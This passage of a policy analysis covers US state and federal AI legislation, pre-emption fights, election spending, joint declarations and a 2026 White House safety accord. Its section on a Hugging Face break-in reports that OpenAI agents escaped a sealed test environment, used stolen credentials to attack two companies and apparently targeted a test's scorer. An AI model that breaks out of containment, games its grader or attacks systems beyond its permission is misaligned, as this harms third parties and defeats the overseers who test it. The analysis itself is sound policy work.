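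The laws also regulate different groups. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, while thousands of businesses use software to choose employees or tenants. Test results for a dangerous capability may have to stay secret, but a rejected applicant needs an individual explanation. Both states' constitutions limit a bill to one subject, though "artificial intelligence" could probably count as one.

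California's legislators knew about both present harms and catastrophic risk. The committee reviewing SB 1047 in June opened its analysis with a letter from AI company employees, who listed entrenched inequality and manipulation alongside human extinction. The earlier Senate analysis included the federal Blueprint's principles on algorithmic discrimination. The legislators still did not create a duty concerning discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map of research papers shows a similar gap between concerns and remedies.

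Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired that Assembly committee, had her own discrimination bill, AB 2930. It would have required yearly impact assessments of automated decision tools and, according to Consumer Watchdog, let the state's Civil Rights Department investigate complaints. AB 2930 moved through the legislature in the same months as SB 1047 and failed to pass. SB 1047 may have taken attention away from it, but an earlier version of AB 2930 had already stalled in 2023, before SB 1047 existed.

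### Are the measures independent, or only the coalitions?

SB 53 as written is almost certainly independent, because it may lower the probability of catastrophe but has little effect on biased hiring. Colorado's law is also independent, since it may reduce biased hiring but does little about catastrophic risk. These labels follow from the definitions that drafters chose, so they can't show whether a broader audit law would reduce both kinds of harm.

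Audits of hiring programs and frontier models need different tests, but both require rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and someone has to approve the auditors. Suppose a state office that approves auditors costs $4 million to set up, plus $1 million for expertise in each kind of audit. Two laws with separate offices would cost $10 million, while two laws sharing an office would cost $6 million. Each law could make the other cheaper even if their effects remained independent. California's and Colorado's separate statutes are not evidence against this, because no state has tried sharing an office.

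The coalitions overlap more than the laws do, since unions have backed measures on both agendas. SB 1047's sponsors named the California Federation of Labor Unions as a supporter. In 2026 the federation sponsored SB 947, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026). That bill would forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, and the Senate passed it 29–9.

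Research and advocacy groups have less often supported both kinds of bill. Data & Society and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation joined unions in an October 2025 letter urging Newsom to sign SB 7, an earlier bill on automated decisions at work (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2025). Neither group appears on the April 2024 list for SB 1047. Newsom also vetoed SB 7, about two weeks after signing SB 53, so his vetoes were not limited to bills about speculative risks.

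Separate laws can also leave gaps. Suppose a manager in Colorado pastes job applications into a general-purpose chatbot whose terms forbid that use. California may require the chatbot's developer to publish a framework, but that framework covers catastrophic risk, not hiring. The chatbot falls outside Colorado's definition, so the new law doesn't require the manager to notify applicants. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the applicants may never learn that they have a case.

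Two California bills from 2024 came closer to combining the agendas, and both regulated the state's own use of AI. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April, SB 896 required agencies to tell people when they were communicating with AI and to evaluate automated decision systems before adopting them. It also required emergency officials to analyse threats that AI might pose to energy infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. Newsom signed a version of it in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The bill kept its duties on present harms and catastrophic risk separate, as a joint bill on training data might, so legislators could delete either set without affecting the other.

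The second bill, SB 892, proposed a single set of safety, privacy and nondiscrimination standards and a ban on state purchases of AI services from providers that did not meet them. Like the certification that Arnold and Toner proposed for federal purchases, such standards could serve both agendas. A state can also set the terms of its own contracts without regulating every employer.

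## The fight over federal rules that would override state AI laws

Congress could pre-empt, or override, much of the AI legislation that California, Colorado and other states have enacted. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to pre-empt state AI laws, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed any of their proposals. Opponents of pre-emption include people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risk.

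### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into the year's main budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing rules on AI or automated decision systems, according to the *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. States would also have had to choose between such rules and federal broadband money, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025).

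Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who campaigns for children's online safety, negotiated a shorter and narrower version. She then withdrew her support on the Senate floor, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 52 of them voted to remove it.

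That November, Republicans circulated similar language again, hoping to add it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left it out in December. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputed the legal basis of each step (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's, and EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

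The White House also lobbied state legislators. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286, a Republican bill on frontier developers, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

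In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that for three years it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In July they moved the safety rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill would override state law much more narrowly, by barring states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

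### Who opposed pre-emption, and why

In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 signatories, most of them unions and campaign groups, asked Congress to reject the June draft. Others wrote their own letters, and together they gave at least seven reasons for opposing it.

| Concern | Opponents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Common Sense Media, Fairplay | States have begun to protect children from social media and AI, and the June draft ignored harms from chatbots |
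| Artists' rights | Unions of musicians, actors and writers | States such as Tennessee protect performers against unauthorized AI copies |
| Working conditions | AFL-CIO | States are responding to surveillance and algorithmic firing |
| Civil rights | UnidosUS and other groups | AI already produces biased results in hiring and medical care |
| Consumer protection | Consumer Federation of America | Companies could act with impunity while states lost power to stop them |
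| States' rights | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states | Companies would use the clause in court against state laws |
| Catastrophic risk | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation | States would lose their safeguards before federal ones worked |

The first opposition letters came soon after the House proposal. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) raised both civil rights and consumer protection concerns. In June, actors' and musicians' unions joined others in an AFL-CIO letter (2025) objecting that the moratorium's exceptions were too narrow to save any real safeguard.

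The opposition fits the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement well. The Senate faced a concrete decision, whether to keep a clause or strike it, and most groups had their own reason for wanting it struck. They also shared a modest reason, that states were the only governments doing much about AI. A union and a group worried about bioweapons can both accept that without agreeing on which danger is greater. This resembles the way Sunstein's judges settle a case on a narrow ground.

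The moratorium's defeat fits Stix and Maas's proposal less well, because they wanted the two communities to support a policy together. Removing the moratorium left every state law unchanged and added no new protections. The 99 votes also overstate the agreement. Some senators may have followed Blackburn, and others may have objected, as Common Sense Media had, to putting a policy ban in a budget bill.

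The coalition was still broader than the one behind California's SB 1047. Economic Security California Action, one of that bill's sponsors, signed the June 2026 letter, and so did the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, neither of which appeared among the bill's supporters in April 2024.

### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Groups can oppose the same bill without agreeing on what should replace it, because each needs only one clause it can't accept, and those clauses can differ. Suppose a bill has ten clauses, and each of six groups has a 5% chance of finding any given clause unacceptable. The chance that one group accepts all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the groups judge independently, the chance that all six do is only about 5%. A ban on all state AI laws is a single clause that every group finds unacceptable.

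American procedure also favours the opponents, who can stop a bill in committee, in either chamber or at the president's desk. Industry, civil society and labour soon opposed the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By mid-September, eleven bills containing most of the draft had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the House floor.

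But the opponents have to defeat every attempt at pre-emption. If each of four independent attempts had a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 59%. A blocking coalition can also do little about an executive order, because Congress doesn't vote on it.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of pre-emption point first to the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a December 2026 panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers argued that the burden falls hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from difficult states, according to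 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

The tech trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is more a forecast of growth than a measure of compliance costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

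The White House also cites competition with other countries. Its March 2026 framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and CCIA welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. If state rules slow American developers while foreign governments don't slow theirs, the United States could lose ground without making the technology safer.

The argument from interstate commerce is stronger, especially for frontier models. A company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a strict rule in California affects people in Ohio who had no vote on it. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states partly for such cases. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border either, and even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, thinks the federal government should handle such risks.

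The June letter's signatories answered that the feared patchwork hadn't appeared, because few regulatory bills had passed and their drafters had coordinated them. This doesn't necessarily contradict CCIA's count of 131, which may include laws that place no duties on companies. Frontier legislation supports the signatories' claim. Utah's bill used the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, the same $500 million revenue line for its heaviest duties and the same 15 days for reporting an incident. New York gives developers 72 hours, but a company can meet all three deadlines by following the shortest. But the strictest state then sets the rule for the country, which is what the industry objects to.

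Much of the disagreement is about whether federal law should be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which lets stronger state laws stand. A floor would address the complaint that some states do too little, but it would leave in place many of the differences between state laws that the industry wants to remove. Opponents of pre-emption have mostly asked for a floor. Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) accepts a federal floor but rejects pre-emption.

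### Did exceptions change anyone's mind?

The most obvious attempt to split the opposition came in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Blackburn negotiated with the White House over a package that would override state AI laws for three years in exchange for three online-safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people, and age checks through app stores. Blackburn had done more than anyone to defeat the 2025 moratorium, so she is the clearest case of an opponent who changed sides, although she said her package would override only state laws on the subjects it covered.

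The child-safety groups mostly didn't follow her. Common Sense Media (2025) had worked with her for years but had already rejected her earlier compromise, and it signed the June 2026 letter. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said pre-emption should reach no further than the protections the federal law provides. In The Lion's *GOP faces last chance pre-midterms to protect kids online*, he said he and his colleagues would oppose the broad version that some White House officials wanted.

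Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA after reports that the White House would combine it with pre-emption, according to a statement by the campaign group Fight for the Future in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. Pre-emption also lost some support because of this trade. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that wants relief from state AI rules, urged the administration to abandon the trade because it thought the online-safety bills would restrict free speech.

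Some AI safety groups moved further when a draft included something they wanted. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, had campaigned beside Common Sense Media against the 2025 moratorium. In July 2026 its general counsel called the FRONTIER Act "meaningfully better" than the June draft, though he said important issues remained. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Both comments appear in *What They’re Saying*, which Lori Trahan's office published and which quotes nine organizations. None of the nine signed the June letter, and none is a union or civil rights group. Trahan's office chose the quotations, but the bill has a clear appeal for safety groups because it includes the independent audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53.

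These groups praised the narrower bill without necessarily endorsing its pre-emption clause. One of them, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for independent auditors would take years to build. It also warned that loose drafting could override laws that protect patients and consumers. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation still shared some of the other side's concerns, and signed a separate 2026 letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that asked Congress to protect workers in federal AI law.

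### What one side could gain at the other's expense

As a baseline, suppose that states in the imaginary country already have three kinds of law. Required tests of hiring software prevent 1,500 injuries a year, rules on chatbots for children prevent 700, and required publication of safety plans for frontier models lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 points.

| Federal bill | ΔH, people per year | ΔP, points | Label |
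|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels all three kinds of state law and replaces none | +2,200 | +0.05 | None, as both get worse |
| Cancels the children's and frontier laws, and adds a federal children's law that prevents 1,000 injuries | −300 | +0.05 | Conflicting |
| Replaces the frontier laws with federal audits that lower P by 0.12, but courts also strike down the hiring tests | +1,500 | −0.07 | Conflicting |
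| Adds the same audits and lets stronger state laws stand | 0 | −0.07 | Independent |

A blanket moratorium united the opposition because it makes everyone worse off. Exchanging pre-emption for child safety protections would have reduced present harms but increased catastrophic risk if the White House had got the broad language. Blackburn's narrow version would have left the state frontier laws in place, removing the conflict between the two goals. Cochrane's condition has the same effect, since it stops Congress from overriding state laws on one subject in exchange for protection on another.

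The June draft, by contrast, would override AB 2013, California's law on documenting training data, and parts of the state's law on labelling AI-generated content, according to Trahan's office. Artists and bias researchers want those laws more than people worried about loss of control do. The FRONTIER Act replaces mostly state laws on frontier AI with a federal one, and it preserves state rules for minors, general consumer law and duties on businesses that use AI. It probably weakens protections against present harms only slightly, unless courts read "developer" broadly.

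The June letter's signatories expected courts to read the federal rules broadly. They argued that a company can stop a model from doing something dangerous only by changing how it trains the model, so almost any rule about a model's behaviour becomes a rule about development. They cited critics of a California bill on children and chatbots, who claimed it would force companies to change their training. The argument works well for chatbots but is weaker for lending, because a state can forbid a bank to use a biased program without telling anyone how to build one. The signatories also argued that, however courts rule, a state attorney general with a small budget may drop a case because it would take years to defend.

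We can also estimate the effect of the delay that Americans for Responsible Innovation described. If federal audits start two years after the state laws lapse, the imaginary country's P rises by 0.01 points in those two years and falls by 0.056 over the other eight, so the bill still lowers P by about 0.046 points. If Congress never pays for the auditors, P rises by the full 0.05 points.

### The money spent on the 2026 elections

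Pre-emption also divided the two largest groups of AI super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter rules. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that a single national system is a main point of dispute between such committees.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
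|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Race of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report written while two races were still uncalled. Leading the Future's 85% success rate, against 59% for Public First, means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores lost his Democratic primary in June even though more money was spent for him than against him. The total for that race is uncertain, since Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026),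 summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, gives $21.3 million instead of $23 million.

In the general election, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's discrimination law, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

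Money and AI explain only part of this. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats won across the country and that both networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Public First didn't always side with the left. One of its committees spent over $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive primary challenger.

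### Where pre-emption stood in December 2026

No federal statute overrode state AI laws at the start of December 2026. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan announced that she would turn the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause into a floor that states could exceed. She was also planning broader incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going on without him.

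The new majority now has the harder task of enacting a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support a federal floor, and Trump could veto it. The wording is also unsettled. A state might require reports within 72 hours but only for a few kinds of incident, while the federal law allows 15 days and covers many more. Someone would have to decide whether the state's law is "more protective", and companies would probably take that question to court.

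## Joint declarations of 2025 and 2026

Campaigners and AI company employees signed three prominent declarations, published between October 2025 and July 2026, that were short enough to avoid most of the arguments legislators were having over the wording of bills. Stix and Maas had warned that people can mistake a vague principle for a policy. A concrete demand, unlike a vague principle, names an actor, a duty, a threshold at which the duty begins or ends, and an enforcer to step in if the actor does nothing. If one of these is missing, each signatory can imagine a different one.

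### The ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

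Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The prominent names at the launch did not include the heads of the largest AI developers. The institute had written that many of these companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, so signing would have meant opposing their own companies' plans.

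The institute's reasons, which appear in a separate paragraph above the demand, range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction. The blogger thezvi wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had signed because superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but someone who only fears for their job could sign the same demand. The statement is closer to Sunstein's idea than the pause letter was, because signatories endorse one prohibition and two conditions for lifting it, without making any claim about what today's AI systems are.

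The reasons given for the ban include protecting jobs and liberties, but it would do little about present harms because it covers systems that nobody has built. Biased tenant-screening software, for example, would stay on the market. If the ban works, it is an independent measure.

The duty is fairly clear, but the institute did not say who should act or who should enforce it. Signatories may therefore have different measures in mind, such as an act of Congress or a treaty with China. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but a developer can't easily tell before a training run whether the result will meet that definition.

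The conditions for lifting the ban are also open to interpretation. If 65 of 100 scientists thought superintelligence was safe, some signatories would call this a consensus and others would not. Public buy-in is even harder to measure. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered, so a government could probably find a poll to support whichever decision it preferred.

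Anyone drafting a statute has to settle these points. At least some legislators had started to do so by December 2026, when Senator Sanders and Representative Casar were promoting a bill with a similar ban.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute also convened a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, where participants drafted a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out on 4 March. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration's 33 principles fall under five themes: human control of AI, the concentration of power, the human experience, individual liberty and the accountability of companies.

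More than 40 organizations endorsed the declaration, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, Pause AI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had also signed a letter supporting SB 1047, endorsed it too. The logos at the top of the declaration's website don't include any frontier developers. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society are also missing, though this doesn't show that they refused to sign.

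Many of the principles concern harms that people already suffer. The signatories want companies to stop exploiting children through emotional attachment to chatbots, and to test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts. They oppose AI monopolies and want the economic gains from AI to be widely shared. Other principles aim to prevent catastrophe. They include the same ban on superintelligence, an off switch for powerful systems, and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown.

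Unlike the superintelligence statement, which makes one demand that signatories support for many reasons, this declaration makes several demands. A parents' group that cares mainly about chatbots also signs the ban on self-copying systems, and a group that fears extinction also signs the principle on children. Some signatories surely want both, but for the others the declaration is closer to a bargain.

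Discrimination in hiring, lending or policing is the standard example of a present harm, but it has no principle of its own, probably because conservative and progressive organizations would have struggled to agree on one.

Two weeks before the launch, the institute had polled 1,004 likely voters on the same themes. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI, rejected careless development and wanted companies to be accountable for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the poll measures agreement with principles and does not show how many voters would support a particular rule.

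### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, four months after the declaration, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment in an attempt to reach the answers to a cybersecurity test. They spent four days using stolen credentials to attack Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. METR, an independent evaluator, later judged that the agents seemed to focus more on how the test's scorer worked than on stealing answers.

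Until then, loss of control was treated almost entirely as a catastrophic risk, and a rule requiring companies to contain their agents would have been classed as independent. Now a failure of control had harmed two named companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed further incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands by late September, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

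The containment rule becomes synergistic if such incidents hurt enough people. Suppose agents in the imaginary country break into 20 organizations a year, and each break-in exposes 30 people to serious fraud. A containment rule that halves the number of break-ins prevents 300 injuries a year and lowers P by, say, 0.05 points, so it is synergistic. If there are only two break-ins a year, the same rule prevents 30 injuries, which counts as zero, so the rule is still independent. The July attack apparently hurt nobody physically, so the label depends on what the investigators find in the other cases.

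The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a duty that begins at product release would have come too late. Most proposals for checks on hiring software and chatbots start at release or use. A law meant to cover both a rejected job applicant and a break-in like this one would need duties before and after release.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with tools from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, their misuse protections blocked the work, according to ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A rule that requires models to refuse help with hacking may reduce the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack but leave victims of ordinary attacks worse off, unless it provides a quick way to verify defenders. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that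 a model often lacks the context to distinguish attack from defence.

People therefore drew opposite conclusions about access. The Indian Express reported that leading industry figures used the incident to argue for open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign their letter, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and published its own position. It warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons but denied ever advocating a ban on open weights.

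Some legislators moved closer to the AI safety community. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state frontier laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They urged the laboratories to work together to pace development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked for voluntary action even though their own laws are binding, presumably because those laws require disclosure and can't slow development.

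### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

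A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The most important refusal came from China, which called the campaign for pacing a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September. An international effort without China would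 leave out the country that American companies most fear losing to.

The drafters kept the wording narrow to attract signatures. As thezvi noted, they avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown", distinguished preparing to act from acting now, and didn't say how bad the danger might be. People could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

The signatories' personal comments show that they read the request differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to make it widely known that coordination may be needed, and wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thinks an effort with American support is vital to the liberties of the free world. Laura Weidinger of Google, whose 2021 review of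 language models covered bias and toxic speech, objects to a race without assurances that the technology serves the public interest.

Different tools could satisfy each of the four declarations. An international register of advanced chips would only collect information, while a licence for large training runs would restrict who may build AI. In the imaginary country, a licence received four different labels depending on the forecast and on its effect on competition, so nobody can label a call for "tools" until someone chooses a specific one.

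### Which demands are concrete

The table applies the test to the superintelligence statement, the employees' letter and nine of the declaration's 33 principles, including its most specific ones.

| Demand | Mainly concerns | Actor | Duty | Threshold | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence (statement and declaration) | Catastrophe | None | Clear | Consensus and public support, without a measure | None |
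| Off switch | Catastrophe | Implied: companies | Clear | "Powerful" systems | None |
| No systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown | Catastrophe | Implied: developers | Clear | A stated ability | None |
| Test chatbots for harm to mental health | Present harms | Implied: companies | Clear | Release | None |
| No exploitation of children | Present harms | Companies | Partly clear | Depends on the meaning of "exploit" | None |
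| Label AI content that people could mistake for human work | Present harms | None | Clear | Risk of confusion | None |
| No AI monopolies | Present harms | None | Vague | None | None |
| Share the economic gains | Present harms | None | Vague | None | None |
| Criminal penalties for executives | Both | Executives | Partly clear | Banned products for children, or catastrophic harm | Implied: courts |
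| Develop tools for pacing (employees' letter) | Catastrophe | US government | Vague | None | None |

None of the ten demands meets all four criteria. The declaration's other principles, which include a right to delete personal data and a refusal to grant AI legal personhood, don't specify an agency to enforce them either.

How concrete a demand is doesn't depend on whether it addresses present harms or catastrophic risk. The demand for chatbot tests is nearly specific enough to enact, because a legislature could add a regulator and a list of tests without changing its meaning. The demands about monopoly and jobs are the vaguest, although people who worry about present harms care a great deal about both issues. A union might want the gains shared through higher wages and a conservative family organization through tax credits, but both can support the declaration without settling that disagreement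 first.

The employees clearly said that the government should act, but their letter asked it only to "support" an effort, which it could do by paying for a conference. The campaigners for a superintelligence ban specified a strict duty but did not say who would carry it out.

The penalties for executives are the only demand in the table that covers both agendas. A single clause would apply to an executive who sells a banned product to children and to one whose system causes a catastrophe. But the clause combines two offences under a common punishment, much like the joint bill on training data, and a legislature could drop one of them.

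### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord with six technology executives: Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In August the administration had agreed a framework with the large companies and kept its text private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

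The signers committed their companies to four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
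4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The accord specifies actors and duties more concretely than any of the three declarations. It also brings back outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. The clause on hacking is almost certainly a response to the summer's incidents, and it is the part most likely to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. The accord does not address children, jobs, discrimination or monopoly.

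The accord fails on thresholds and enforcement. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall noted that it sets no consequences for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies don't have to use the same auditor or tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

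The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether a company's controls work as the company intends. Suppose a company sets an alarm for any agent that contacts more than 100 outside servers in an hour. An auditor can confirm that the alarm goes off at 101. But an agent that broke into a hospital using only five servers would not trigger the alarm, and the company would still pass the audit.

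The accord also contains nothing about pacing, as psychologist Gary Marcus observed. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for regulation of every American frontier developer, with mandatory transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. Altman had agreed to accept such evaluators, and Musk had written that "Dario is right". The text that Amodei, Musk and, for OpenAI, Brockman then signed contains only a suggestion that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

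On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This muddles the October 2025 demand, whose signatories wanted to ban something that doesn't yet exist. The government now uses nearly the same word for existing software, such as programs that sort its mail, so a bill to ban superintelligence will have to include its own definition.

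Critics with different concerns mostly objected to the accord because it relied on self-regulation. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety advocate, wrote that "self-regulation isn't working". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation a "recipe for disaster". Maurice Mitchell of the Working Families Party, which campaigns mainly on economic issues, said in Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) that nobody could trust a multi-billion-dollar industry to regulate itself. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. As with pre-emption, people with different worries found it easier to reject a text together than to write one. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

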